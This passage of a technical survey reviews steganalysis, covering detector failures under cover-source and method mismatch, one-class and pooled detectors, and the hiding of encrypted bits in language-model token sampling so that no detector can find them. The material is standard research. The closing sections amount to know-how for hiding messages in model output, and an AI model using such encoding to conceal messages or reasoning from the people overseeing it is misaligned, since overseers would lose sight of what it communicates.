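When the analyst trained and tested with the same version, the average error was about 30%. Training with version 7 and testing with version 6b raised it to about 50%. The detector then flagged 31% of covers and 30% of stego images, so an alarm was no evidence of hidden data. Training with version 6b and testing with version 7 left the average error at 29%, but false alarms rose from 29% to 44% and misses fell from 29% to 13%, as they would if the threshold had moved. The sender's version made almost no difference.

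The analyst can therefore prevent this loss by using the same software throughout. Beneš and colleagues chose these two versions because earlier work had found the largest differences between them, so most updates probably cause a smaller loss.

### Deep hiding with new covers

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test in their benchmark of deep hiding. They trained detectors on one cover collection and tested them on the other, keeping the hiding method the same. The table shows some of the largest failures and a method that transferred well.

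| Hiding method | Training covers → test covers | Detectors | F1 on matched covers | F1 on new covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS | ALASKA#2 → DIV2K | XuNet, Yedroudj-Net, YeNet, StegNet | 0.97–0.99 | 0.01–0.03 |
| HiNet | DIV2K → ALASKA#2 | Rich-model classifier, XuNet, StegNet, SiaStegNet | 0.94–1.00 | 0.02–0.24 |
| CLPSTNet | DIV2K → ALASKA#2 | StegNet, SiaStegNet | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.18 |
| FNNS | ALASKA#2 → DIV2K | XuNet, Yedroudj-Net, StegNet, SiaStegNet | 0.92–0.98 | 0.32–0.48 |
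| RoSteALS | Both directions | StegNet | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.98 |

Most neural detectors also stayed nearly perfect on PRIS and CRoSS in both directions. Sun and colleagues conclude that some detectors learn the statistics of a particular cover collection instead of traces of embedding. As in their tests across methods, an F1 near zero does not show whether a new threshold would help.

The hiding network may have changed along with the covers, however. Sun and colleagues trained most of the hiding networks separately on each collection, and they do not say which version made the stego images for this test. The version of DS trained on ALASKA#2 changes pictures in either collection by about 4.5 brightness levels on average, while the version trained on DIV2K changes them by about 6.5. If each collection's stego images came from the version trained on that collection, the detectors faced a differently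 trained hiding network as well as new covers, and the mismatch was partly one of method.

This explanation fits the two methods that transferred best, CRoSS and PRIS. CRoSS uses one ready-made image generator for both collections, and the two versions of PRIS alter covers by almost the same amount. How strongly a method alters covers does not explain the contrast, since DS alters them about as much as PRIS. But RoSteALS does not fit the explanation, because its two versions also differ a good deal and StegNet still detected it. Running the same trained copy of each hiding network on both collections would settle the question.

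### Separating the two causes

To measure how much of a failure comes from the covers and how much from the method, an experimenter has to vary them separately. This takes four tests. Suppose that they give these error rates:

| | Same hiding method as in training | New hiding method |
|---|---|---|
| Same source of covers as in training | 10% | 30% |
| New source of covers | 30% | 40% |

Each change alone adds 20 points to the error, but both together add only 30, partly because a detector that guesses is wrong just 50% of the time, which limits how far the error can rise. Someone who ran only the first and last tests could not divide those 30 points between the two causes. Even with all four results, the covers' share depends on the hiding method. Retraining on the right covers would cut the error by 10 points if the method is new and by 20 if it is familiar.

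The two causes can also interact. In the linear model, the overlap between the traces of methods A and B depends on aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ describes the covers. A detector may therefore transfer well between methods on pictures from one camera and poorly on pictures from another.

Butora and Fridrich ran the two tests in the top row, and Giboulot and colleagues ran the two in the left column. In *A H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Algorithm Based on CU Block Structure Gradients*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran only the first and last kinds of test, on video. They studied methods that hide data in how a video encoder divides each frame into blocks. In the test they label cover-source mismatch, they trained detectors on 1080p video with two hiding methods and tested them on 480p video with two others. The 480p clips also used a different pattern of frame types.

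Two of the five networks performed close to chance in most cases. Zhang and colleagues' network did best, and it had reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the same two methods in matched tests at 480p. But the experiment can't show whether the resolution or the hiding method caused the failures, because it didn't test the familiar methods at 480p or the unfamiliar ones at 1080p. The team had already produced all the videos needed for those tests.

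### Payload size

Images may also carry a payload size that the detector's training set did not include. Mallet and colleagues group this with changes of hiding method, because both change the embedding but not the cover images. In the simplest case, though, a smaller payload shifts the statistics in the same direction but less far, so the detector needs a new threshold but not new weights.

Suppose a full payload shifts the detector's scores for stego images by 3 standard deviations, and the threshold is halfway, at 1.5. If a smaller payload shifts them by only 1.5, the detector misses half of the stego images, and its average error rises from 7% to 28%. A detector trained on the smaller payload would still have an error of 23%. So 16 points of the increase come from the weaker signal, and only about 6 from the mismatch.

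With content-adaptive embedding, the direction changes too, because a longer message pushes more of the changes into pixels the method would otherwise avoid. At the maximum payload of about 1.58 bits per pixel, any adaptive method changes two thirds of all pixels without favoring any of them, which makes it the same as ±1 embedding. A detector trained on very large payloads may therefore learn a somewhat different trace from the one a short message leaves.

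An analyst can train on a mixture of payloads. Zhang and colleagues merged clips with three payload sizes and three compression settings, and their network reached 94% to 100% accuracy, often higher than when they trained on each setting separately. However, they split the merged samples at random, so versions of the same clip may have ended up in both the training and the test set, which would make the test too easy.

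Abecidan and colleagues point out that a sender can exploit cover-source mismatch to hide larger payloads, because a badly matched detector lets them through.

### Remedies aimed at the covers

One simple remedy is feature centring, which subtracts each source's average from its features. In *A mishmash of methods for mitigating the model mismatch mess*, Ker and Pevný (2014) tested centring and simple ensembles on Flickr photographs, with the hiding method and the detector fixed. These techniques reduced the penalty considerably but did not remove it. Under the linear model, some penalty should remain because centring corrects shifted averages but not changed correlations.

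Another approach is to train on a mixture of sources. In experiments by Giboulot and colleagues, a detector trained on a mixture of cameras never had a regret above 3.6 points, and for the iPad processing the maximum was 3.4. The mixed training sets were no larger than the others, whereas older detectors based on rich models had needed far more examples to benefit from a mixture. But the mixtures contained every source that appeared in the tests, so the results do not show how well the approach works on an unanticipated source.

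The analyst can instead identify the source first and then use a detector trained for it. In *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch* (2014), Pasquet, Bringay and Chaumont proposed an early version that groups similar images. In *Facing the cover source mismatch on JPHide* (2018), Borghys, Bas and Bruyninckx trained a classifier to recognise how software had processed an image, and then a detector for images processed in that way. The hidden data did not disturb the classifier, and the detector did better than one trained on a mixture and nearly as well as a fully matched one. Mallet and colleagues note that there are too many possible sources to cover, and that mistakes in identifying the source add to the detector's own mistakes.

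Choosing from a pool works only if the pool contains something similar to the images under inspection. Abecidan and colleagues therefore create a training source to order, with a procedure called TADA:

1. The analyst collects about 500 unlabelled images that went through the same processing, and reads the quantization table from the files.
2. A program takes raw photographs from a research collection, applies a small filter with adjustable weights, and compresses the results with that table.
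3. The program extracts noise residuals from both sets of images and compares how they vary together and how their values are distributed.
4. It adjusts the filter to reduce the differences, with a penalty for unrealistic pictures.
5. The analyst uses the finished filter to make new covers, hides data in copies of them with the sender's method, and trains a detector on the pairs.

Some or all of the 500 images may already contain hidden data, so the program compares only small patches that the sender's method would rarely change.

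In a first test, Abecidan and colleagues processed photographs with a known filter and made every target image a stego image. For a denoising filter, training on raw photographs with only JPEG compression applied gave a regret of 50 points, which TADA reduced to 2. For a sharpening filter, TADA reduced the regret from 27 points to 0.

They then used pictures from three Flickr users whose editing habits they did not know. A matched detector had an error of only 1% to 3% on these pictures. The table gives the regret in percentage points. The ranges for TADA span target sets with only covers, only stego images, and a mix of both.

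| How the analyst obtained the training source | Sony user | Nikon user | Canon user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the quantization table only | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixing eight varied sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Picking the closest of the eight for the whole set | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| Picking one of the eight for each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| TADA | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

TADA did best on two of the three users and reasonably well on the third, where picking a source for each image happened to work perfectly. It still left about 25 points of regret on the Canon pictures. A single filter cannot imitate resizing or more complicated editing, and TADA also assumes that all the target images were processed the same way.

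Another possible weakness is that TADA always uses the same demosaicking method. The stated reason is that this step matters little, but the iPad results suggest that it does matter. A detector trained on images from one demosaicking method had an error of 40% on images from another in the same program, compared with 2.7% for a matched detector.

The comparison may also understate how well mixtures work. Every training set contained 1,000 pairs of cover and stego images, so the mixture had only 125 pairs from each source. All the detectors were simple linear classifiers. A neural network with more data might gain more from a mixture, as EfficientNet did.

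To use TADA, an analyst must also know the hiding method, both to choose the patches and to make the training pairs. Without the patch selection, TADA did not reliably find a suitable filter when the Flickr images contained hidden data. An analyst who does not know the method therefore cannot count on TADA to remove even the cover-source mismatch.

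## Can a detector be built for methods nobody has shown it?

An analyst who has no examples of a hiding method can usually still collect ordinary photographs. A one-class detector trains on these covers alone and flags any image whose statistics fall outside their range, whatever the cause.

Lyu and Farid, in *Steganalysis Using Color Wavelet Statistics and One-Class Support Vector Machines*, built such a detector for colour JPEG photographs. They split each picture into bands of finer and coarser detail, predicted each value from its neighbours, and summarised the values and the prediction errors in 216 numbers. Treating these numbers as coordinates, they looked for a small sphere that encloses most of the covers. Its centre and radius r minimise

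r² + (1 / νn) Σ ξᵢ,

where n is the number of covers, ξᵢ measures how far cover i lies outside the sphere, and ν controls how many covers may lie outside. A single sphere also encloses a lot of empty space, so they tried sorting the covers into groups and giving each group its own sphere.

They trained on 32,000 photographs and tested on 8,000 others and on stego versions made by five programs. For comparison, they trained ordinary two-class detectors on covers and Jsteg images, with and without F5 images. The table shows the share of images flagged when the message was about 19 kilobytes.

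| Test images | Two-class, trained on Jsteg | Two-class, trained on Jsteg and F5 | One-class, four spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers (false alarms) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Jsteg | 95.2% | 92.4% | 65.7% |
| F5 | 48.1% | 69.7% | 51.4% |
| Outguess | 76.3% | 78.6% | 62.5% |
| JPHide | 38.9% | 64.4% | 58.3% |
| Steghide | 52.6% | 79.6% | 42.4% |

The one-class detector, trained without stego images, caught 30 percentage points fewer Jsteg images than the two-class detector trained on Jsteg, but 19 points more JPHide images. It also did worse on Outguess and Steghide, although neither detector had trained on them. Adding F5 to the two-class detector's training set helped more than removing stego images from training, even on the three programs the detector still had not trained on.

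With messages of only 300 bytes, the order reversed. The one-class detector flagged 12% to 15% of the images from every program, and the detector trained on Jsteg and F5 flagged 3% to 9%. But the one-class detector may not have been responding to the messages. A version with a single sphere flagged 14.6% of Steghide images carrying 19 kilobytes and 15.3% of those carrying 300 bytes, but only 0.1% of covers. Sixty times as much hidden data should leave a stronger trace. The detector may have picked up how the programs rewrite JPEG files, a clue that would no longer help if the sender used different software.

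### The price of looking in every direction

The linear model from earlier sections shows why one-class detection is weak on known methods. A targeted detector looks for a shift in one direction. A one-class detector doesn't know the direction, so it has to add up the squared deviations of all the features. With n independent features, this total averages n for covers and has a standard deviation of √(2n). Hidden data that shifts the features by d standard deviations raises the average by d², which gives a signal of

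d² / √(2n).

For d = 3 and 216 features, the signal is 9 / 20.8 ≈ 0.43, compared with 3 for a targeted detector. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the one-class detector detects about 12% of the stego images, while the targeted detector detects about 91%.

That 12% does not depend on the direction of the shift, so the one-class detector would do equally well on a method such as −F5, whose trace runs opposite to those of related methods. But in this example, a targeted detector does better on any unfamiliar method whose trace has a cosine above about 0.15 with the trace it learned. The estimated cosines for pairs of modern adaptive methods were all above 0.4.

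More detailed statistics make the problem worse. With the 34,671 features of the Spatial Rich Model, the signal would be only 0.03 if the features were independent. Many of them overlap, so the signal weakens less than that.

An unusual camera also moves an image away from the average cover. A targeted detector responds only to the part of that shift along its own direction, but a one-class detector responds to all of it. Lyu and Farid took their photographs from a single website, so their 1% false-alarm rate may not hold for pictures from elsewhere. Using more than four spheres to fit the training covers more closely raised false alarms considerably, even on photographs from the same website.

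A detector can instead decline to answer when an image is unlike anything in its training set. In *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, the final report of a project with Andrew Ker, Pevný (2014) pairs a one-class detector that has learned only from covers with another that has learned only from stego images. An image that just one of them accepts gets that detector's label. If both or neither accept it, the result is "don't know". Both detectors should often reject images made with an unfamiliar hiding method, and "don't know" is a better result than a confident "cover".

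The test of this idea varied the photographer, not the hiding method. On pictures from unfamiliar photographers, an ordinary two-class detector had a false-alarm rate of 16.5% and a miss rate of 5.9%. The pair reduced these to 4.1% and 0.8%, but left 54% of the images unclassified. Even on pictures from familiar photographers, it left 24% unclassified.

### Choosing what to train on

A less drastic approach is to train on covers and one hiding method that transfers well to others. *Algorithm Mismatch in Spatial Steganalysis* (Reinders, Lin and colleagues, 2019) argues that collecting examples of every method soon becomes unmanageable. The researchers used rich-model statistics to train each classifier on one method (±1 embedding, MiPOD, S-UNIWARD or WOW), then tested it on all four. The photographs came from BOSSbase and six iPhones.

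They describe the error rates as "decent" for classifiers trained on any of the three adaptive methods. Classifiers trained on ±1 embedding also detected the adaptive methods decently after the threshold was adjusted. Reinders (2020), in *Statistical methods for digital image forensics*, singles this out as the most notable result. The need for an adjustment suggests that part of the loss in accuracy came from a misplaced threshold, as can happen when a detector trained on an easily detected method is tested on harder ones.

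In experiments by Singh and colleagues, training a detector on MiPOD added at most 7 points to its error on the other three methods, compared with 11 for S-UNIWARD and about 19 for WOW and HILL. MiPOD was therefore the safest of the four to train on, but they could establish this only by testing on the other methods. All four are also content-adaptive, and Butora and Fridrich found that training only on such methods can leave a detector poor at detecting ±1 embedding.

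Li, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Driven Feature Based Steganalysis Approach*, use a four-step procedure to try to find the closest known method and then apply a detector made for it. Their library holds covers and four JPEG hiding methods: J-UNIWARD, nsF5, UED and UERD.

1. For each of the ten pairs among these five classes, they train an SRNet to tell the two classes apart.
2. They run every suspect image through all ten networks and take 512 numbers from inside each.
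3. A classifier built from many small decision trees converts each set of numbers into a vote for one of the five classes.
4. They add up the votes over the whole batch of images and apply the detector trained on the winning method.

In one test on UED images, UED received 51% of the votes and the runner-up, J-UNIWARD, received 21%. At a payload of 0.1 bits per non-zero coefficient, the approach improved detection by more than 15% on average at JPEG quality 75, and by about 10% at quality 95, compared with an SRNet trained on the wrong hiding method.

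That is a weak baseline, however. A natural alternative is to train one network on all four methods. Butora and Fridrich trained one on seven and lost only 0.8 to 5.7 points. The matching approach also needs more networks as the library grows, from 10 for four methods to 210 for twenty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it handles only known methods. Given a fifth method, the vote would still pick one of the existing classes, and the result would depend on whether the library included a similar method.

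### Hiding more data in the suspect images

Another technique hides more data in the suspect images to get information from them. *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2016) introduced a version that starts with a large batch A, which may contain both covers and stego images. The analyst embeds random data in every image to produce batch B, then embeds again to produce batch C. The analyst then trains a classifier to separate A from C and applies it to B.

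Suppose that each embedding moves an image one step along a line. Covers start at 0 and stego images at 1, so A occupies positions 0 and 1, while C occupies 2 and 3. The classifier puts its boundary at about 1.5. In batch B, the original covers are at 1, on A's side, and the original stego images are at 2, on C's side. The analyst has sorted the images without a separate training set, so training covers and test covers cannot be mismatched. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías tested this method on eight image collections with ±1 embedding, HUGO and WOW, and it beat earlier methods in most cases.

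However, the analyst must embed with the sender's method at roughly the sender's payload. If the sender's method leaves an unrelated trace, the stego images start at 0 on this line and then move along it just as covers do, so the classifier cannot tell the two apart.

Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, use the same operation to check whether a detector is working. They train one classifier to separate covers from stego images and another to separate stego images from "double stego" images, which carry two layers of hidden data. Stego and double stego images can be separated because the second embedding changes more pixels and leaves some of them two brightness levels from their original value instead of one.

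The analyst embeds more data in each suspect image and runs both classifiers on the original and the new version. If the first classifier labels the original a cover, the second should label the new version single stego. If the first labels the original stego, the second should label the new version double stego. Only two of the 16 possible combinations of the four answers are consistent.

Inconsistent results for an image suggest that the detector is doing no better than chance on it, and so is wrong half the time. The detector's error rate should therefore be about half the share of inconsistent images. The table shows how accurate this estimate was for a rich-model detector trained on BOSSbase images with HILL at 0.4 bpp. Each test set had 500 covers and 500 HILL images.

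| Source of test images | Inconsistent images | Predicted error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSbase | 482 | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| BOWS2 | 873 | 43.7% | 45.3% |
| ALASKA | 950 | 47.5% | 48.1% |

The analyst can make this prediction without knowing which images contain hidden data. The prediction can also reveal a detector that is right by luck. On a set containing only BOWS2 stego images, the detector's actual error was 1.4%, but the predicted error was 47.8%. The detector was labelling nearly every BOWS2 image as stego, so it would have been almost useless on a mixed set.

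Passing the check does not make an individual answer reliable. In the mixed BOWS2 set, the detector gave consistent answers for 127 images and was wrong about 90 of them. An analyst who sees hundreds of inconsistencies should distrust the whole batch.

Megías and Lerch-Hostalot later tried the check with a change of hiding method. They tested 500 covers and 500 S-UNIWARD images, using a detector trained on HILL and HILL for the extra embedding. The detector's error was 21.7%, and 500 images were inconsistent. On HILL images, the error was 24.4% and 482 were inconsistent. The number of inconsistencies therefore barely reflected the change of method. The detector had transferred well, since its 21.7% error was close to the 20.3% error of a detector trained on S-UNIWARD in the earlier experiments.

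The check measures whether the detector's answers are consistent with each other, and they can stay consistent even when the hiding method is unfamiliar. If the method's images look like covers to both classifiers, they will pass as consistent covers. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías acknowledge that the check cannot find images that all the classifiers get wrong.

The check can help when the method is known but the payload is not. More of the inconsistencies fall on images classified as covers when the analyst's guess at the payload is too high, and on images classified as stego when it is too low. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot started with a high guess and lowered it until more fell on stego images, which gave the right payload in six of eight tests. A wrong guess makes the predicted error less accurate. For HILL images at 0.4 bpp and a guess of 0.2 bpp, the predicted error was 42% and the actual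 error was 28.5%.

### Recovering the hidden picture

Wang and colleagues call their approach to detecting deep hiding zero-shot because the detector's training includes no stego images from the methods it has to detect. They train an invertible network based on HiNet so that, when run backwards, it recovers the hidden picture from a stego image and returns the cover itself if given a cover.

The test runs an image backwards through the network and compares the output with the input. If the two look alike, it classifies the image as a cover. If they differ, it classifies the image as stego, and the output is often a rough version of the hidden picture. The dividing line is a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 14 brightness levels out of 255. An investigator can also look at the recovered picture, whereas an ordinary detector gives only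 a score.

Training on a single hiding network would expose the detector to only one strength of embedding. Wang and colleagues therefore use residual augmentation, which removes a random share of the changes from each training image:

new stego = first stego + λ × (cover − first stego),

with λ drawn afresh for each image from between 0 and 1. If a pixel is 100 in the cover and 108 in the first stego image, λ = 0.75 gives 102. The network thus has to recover pictures from traces of many strengths.

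The table compares the network's accuracy with that of StegNet, one of the six ordinary detectors, after training on pictures of faces and testing on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Hiding method | StegNet | Recovery without augmentation | Recovery with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 88.2% | 96.9% | 87.3% |
| HiNet | 63.1% | 71.9% | 87.3% |
| LiDiNet | 50.4% | 49.9% | 82.7% |
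| StegFormer, one image | 50.0% | 50.1% | 76.6% |
| StegMamba | 78.2% | 81.5% | 87.1% |
| DeepMIH | 74.4% | 93.6% | 87.4% |
| StegFormer, several images | 62.7% | 84.5% | 87.4% |

The lowest figure, 76.55% for single-image StegFormer, was also the lowest across all three test collections. Augmentation raised detection of LiDiNet and single-image StegFormer from guesswork to a useful level. It lowered detection by 6 to 10 points for DeepMIH and the method by Weng and colleagues, both of which the network already detected well.

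When the training and test data differ, many of the rival detectors' results are no better than random guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%. Wang and colleagues say this of the rival detectors generally, but SRNet reached 89.1% on ImageNet when detecting the method by Weng and colleagues, slightly better than the new detector.

Five of the seven figures in the last column lie between 87.1% and 87.4%. Such different hiding methods are unlikely to produce the same number of misses unless there were almost none, so the remaining errors are probably false alarms. If the detector caught every stego image in a balanced test, an accuracy of 87.4% would mean it flagged about 25% of covers. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so this is an inference. They chose the 25-decibel threshold from results on DIV2K, where accuracy was 98% to 100%. A stricter threshold might suit ImageNet better,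 but the detector would then miss more stego images.

The approach covers a narrow family of methods. All the methods tested use a neural network to hide whole pictures inside other pictures, and HiNet is also the basis of the detector. Wang and colleagues did not test classical methods such as HILL, which leave much fainter changes and typically carry encrypted data. With encrypted data, there would be no picture to recover, and the output might well look like the input.

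### Judging senders instead of files

All these approaches judge files one at a time or in a batch with no known sender. An analyst who knows who sent each file can combine weak evidence across a sender's files. If hidden data raises a detector's score by only 0.2 standard deviations, a test on one file with a 5% false-alarm rate catches about 7% of stego files. Averaging the scores of 400 files divides the random variation by √400 = 20, so the same increase equals 4 standard deviations of the average, and the test catches 99% of senders who hide data in every file.

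Pooling evidence across files limits how much a sender can hide over time. Suppose each file's signal is proportional to its payload m. Over N files, the pooled signal is proportional to m√N, so to keep the same risk, a sender has to reduce m in proportion to 1/√N. The total payload, Nm, then grows only as √N, so a hundred times as many files can carry only ten times as much hidden data. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* found this square-root growth in the secure capacity of a set of files.

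Pooling also magnifies differences between cameras. If innocent senders' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the signal in this example cannot exceed 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, however many files are pooled. The analyst has to compare senders and look for one who stands out from the normal variation.

Ker and Pevný (2012), in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, did this for up to 4,000 users of a social network, with up to 200 images from each. The procedure needs no labelled examples:

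1. The analyst extracts statistics from every image and rescales them so that they vary equally and independently.
2. For every pair of senders, the analyst measures how far apart their images are. In the simplest version, this is the distance between the two senders' averages.
3. The analyst compares each sender's distance from the nearest other senders with those senders' distances from their own neighbours. If a sender is 6 units from the nearest others and they are 2 units from theirs, the resulting score, called the local outlier factor, is about 3. A typical sender scores about 1.
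4. The analyst ranks the senders by this score.

Comparing senders only with their neighbours allows for groups of people who use similar cameras. In the experiments Pevný summarises, one sender out of 100, 400 or 1,600 hid data with F5 in a set of 100 images. The procedure identified that sender at total payloads above about 0.15 bits per non-zero coefficient.

These experiments used 274 statistics per image. A newer set of 7,850 did worse because noise from the extra statistics accumulated, as the formula for one-class detection predicts. Pevný and Ker therefore used examples of one hiding method to select directions that respond to embedding but vary little between covers. The first direction is essentially the linear detector's Σ⁻¹a.

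This again requires a hiding method, but not necessarily the one the sender used. The table shows the guilty sender's average rank among 100, where 1 is perfect and 50.5 is what guessing would give. The sender hid a total of 0.1 bits per non-zero coefficient in as few images as possible.

| Sender's method | Directions chosen without a hiding method | Chosen with F5 | Chosen with nsF5 | Chosen with JPHide | Chosen with Outguess | Chosen with Steghide |
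|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | 40.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| nsF5 | 38.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| JPHide | 38.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Outguess | 26.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Steghide | 23.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Even with the worst choice of method, the guilty sender's average rank was 15.5, far better than with no method at all. A partial overlap between two traces may be too weak to detect in one file but strong enough to detect over a hundred. The figures are somewhat optimistic because each uses the number of directions that gave the best test result, and an analyst could not know that number beforehand.

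The sender can respond by packing the payload into a few images. This moves the sender's average less than spreading the payload out, so it works better against a comparison of averages. A distance measure that gives more weight to large deviations detects the packed images more easily but does worse against an even spread, so each side's best choice depends on the other's.

The test conditions also favoured the analyst. The social network had saved all the images at the same JPEG quality, which removed what is usually the largest difference between sources, and only one sender was hiding anything. Even so, Pevný names differences between cameras and users as the main reason for false accusations. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025), in *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis*, stress that false alarms make it harder to find a steganographer in settings such as social networks.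 A ranking also always puts someone first, even when nobody is hiding anything.

### What each approach assumes

The approaches replace knowledge of the sender's method with other requirements, and they fail when those are not met.

| Approach | What the analyst needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One-class detection | Covers from the same sources as the suspect files | The trace is weak, or the camera is unusual |
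| Training on one method | A method whose trace overlaps with the unknown one | The two traces are unrelated |
| Matching to a library | The sender's method or a close relative in the library | The method is new and has no close relative there |
| Re-embedding | The approximate method and payload, and a batch of files | Stego images from another method behave like covers |
| Recovering the picture | A sender who hides pictures with a neural network | The payload is small or is not a picture |
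| Pooled detection | Many files from each sender, and mostly innocent senders | The sender sends few files, or innocent senders differ too much |

Only one-class detection and the basic form of pooling assume nothing about the hiding method. Both depend heavily on knowing what is normal for covers, which is difficult when cameras and editing vary. Of the approaches tested on unfamiliar classical methods, pooling with directions learned from a different hiding method makes the best use of partial overlap between the two methods. However, it needs about a hundred images per sender and cannot identify which of them carry the payload.

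## What changes when a generative model produces the carrier?

Most hiding methods discussed so far change an existing file. Nobody knows the exact statistics of photographs, so the sender can't be sure that the changes leave no trace. In generative steganography, the sender has a model generate a new text or picture, and the hidden data determines choices that would otherwise be random. The model computes the exact probability of each choice, so the sender can hide data without changing how often each one occurs.

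### Hidden bits in place of random numbers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program uses a random number to pick one. A sender can replace the random numbers with encrypted message bits, which look just as random. The recipient runs the same model on the same prompt, gets the same probabilities, and works out which bits led to each token.

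Suppose four tokens are possible, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The sender gives them the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 and picks the token whose code matches the next bits of the message. In this prefix code, no code is the beginning of another, so the recipient can tell where each one ends. Random bits begin with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each, so the sender picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The text carries 1.75 bits per token on average, which equals the entropy of the choice, a measure of its unpredictability. No scheme can reliably carry more without changing the probabilities.

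Real probabilities are rarely so convenient. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the sender uses one bit to choose between them, the likelier token appears about 50 times in a hundred choices instead of 60. The distortion is worst where one token is almost certain to come next. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which "coli" is overwhelmingly likely to be the next token. A prefix code has to assign at least one bit to every token, so even a token with a probability of 0.95 would appear at most half of the time.

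### A limit on every detector

In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed judging a hiding method by how far the probability distribution of stego objects, P_s, differs from that of covers, P_c. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P_c(x) ln(P_c(x) / P_s(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible object x. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which Cachin called perfect security. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For the choice between 0.6 and 0.4,

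0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats.

That is very little, but the divergences of successive tokens add up, so 100 such choices give 2 nats.

The divergence limits what any detector can achieve, whatever its design or training:

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(KL / 2).

The best possible detector's error rates add up to 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of objects. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL / 2). The table applies this limit to the example and compares it with the best test, which counts how often the more likely token appears.

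| Number of choices | KL divergence | Lower limit on the sum of the error rates | Sum for the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 nats | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.5 nats | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 2 nats | 0 | 0.31 |

A detector whose false-alarm and miss rates sum to 1 is no better than guessing. The limit is useful only when the divergence is small, since at 2 nats it doesn't rule out even a perfect detector.

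When there is zero divergence between the distributions of cover and stego texts, a detector's false-alarm and miss rates sum to at least 1, so a detector that flags 5% of covers must miss at least 95% of stego texts. An image analyst who obtained examples of an unfamiliar hiding method could usually retrain the detector and recover much of the lost accuracy. Against a perfectly secure scheme, retraining would not help, even with a million examples made with the sender's own model, and neither would knowing the method.

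Perfect security, in which carriers with and without a hidden message have the same distribution, is an old goal. According to *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), Cachin's scheme made the two distributions close but generally not equal. The paper gives a scheme that makes them equal for simple sources in which each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones, and shows that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable. Ordinary writing and photographs have no known distribution, but a language model provides one, though only for its own output.

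Practical schemes do not quite meet Cachin's definition because they derive their random numbers from a short key with a pseudo-random generator. Their designers therefore prove computational security, meaning that any detector with realistic computing power does at most negligibly better than guessing, because a better one would also break the generator.

Experiments agree with the proofs. Yan and Murawaki generated 5,000 pairs of ordinary and stego texts with each of three language models and trained three neural detectors on each collection. Accuracy was between 47.6% and 52.6% for both schemes they tested. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *SparSamp*, trained three other detectors on 10,000 pairs and got error rates of 49.6% to 50.1%. These results would prove little without a proof that also covers better detectors, since StegExpose too came close to guessing on images that better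 detectors caught easily.

### The square-root law for altered covers

A sender who alters covers without knowing their exact distribution has to accept some divergence. When embedding shifts a probability p by a small amount ε, the divergence is about

ε² / (2p(1 − p)),

so halving the shift cuts the divergence to a quarter. Suppose that the sender changes a share β of an image's n pixels. The total divergence is then roughly proportional to nβ², so at a fixed risk the number of changed pixels, nβ, can grow only as √n. An image with four times as many pixels can therefore safely carry only about twice as much data. This is the square-root law, and Ker's result for batches of files has the same form.

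The square root law does not apply to a scheme with zero divergence. Hiding more does not make detection more likely, so a text twice as long can carry twice as much hidden data.

Senders who alter images can sometimes beat the square-root law against a particular detector. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes experiments in which the sender spread a payload over up to 16,000 images. The sender used a copy of the warden's detector to find images in which hidden data barely changed the detector's output. At a fixed risk of detection, the payload grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.85. A hundred times as many images could carry about 50 times as much data, compared with 10 times under the square-root law.

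The reason is that the detector barely responds to a fair number of images, even when they are full. If the share of images whose squared response is below x grows as x^b for small x, Dworetzky and Fridrich show that a sender who fills the least responsive images first can hide an amount proportional to N^(1/(1+b)) in N images. When b = 1, this amount grows as the square root of N. The more images there are with almost no response, the smaller b is and the closer growth comes to linear. When the sender's detector differed from the warden's, the payload was generally smaller and grew more slowly, even if the sender's detector was better. The exponent therefore depends on which images a particular detector barely responds to, whereas the square-root argument through KL divergence concerns the best possible detector.

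### Five ways to preserve the probabilities

Handling probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4 without distortion is harder than using a prefix code, and the main schemes that do it lose capacity or take more computing time. Most of them in effect place the tokens along a line from 0 to 1, giving each token a stretch as long as its probability. A random number between 0 and 1 then picks the token whose stretch it falls in.

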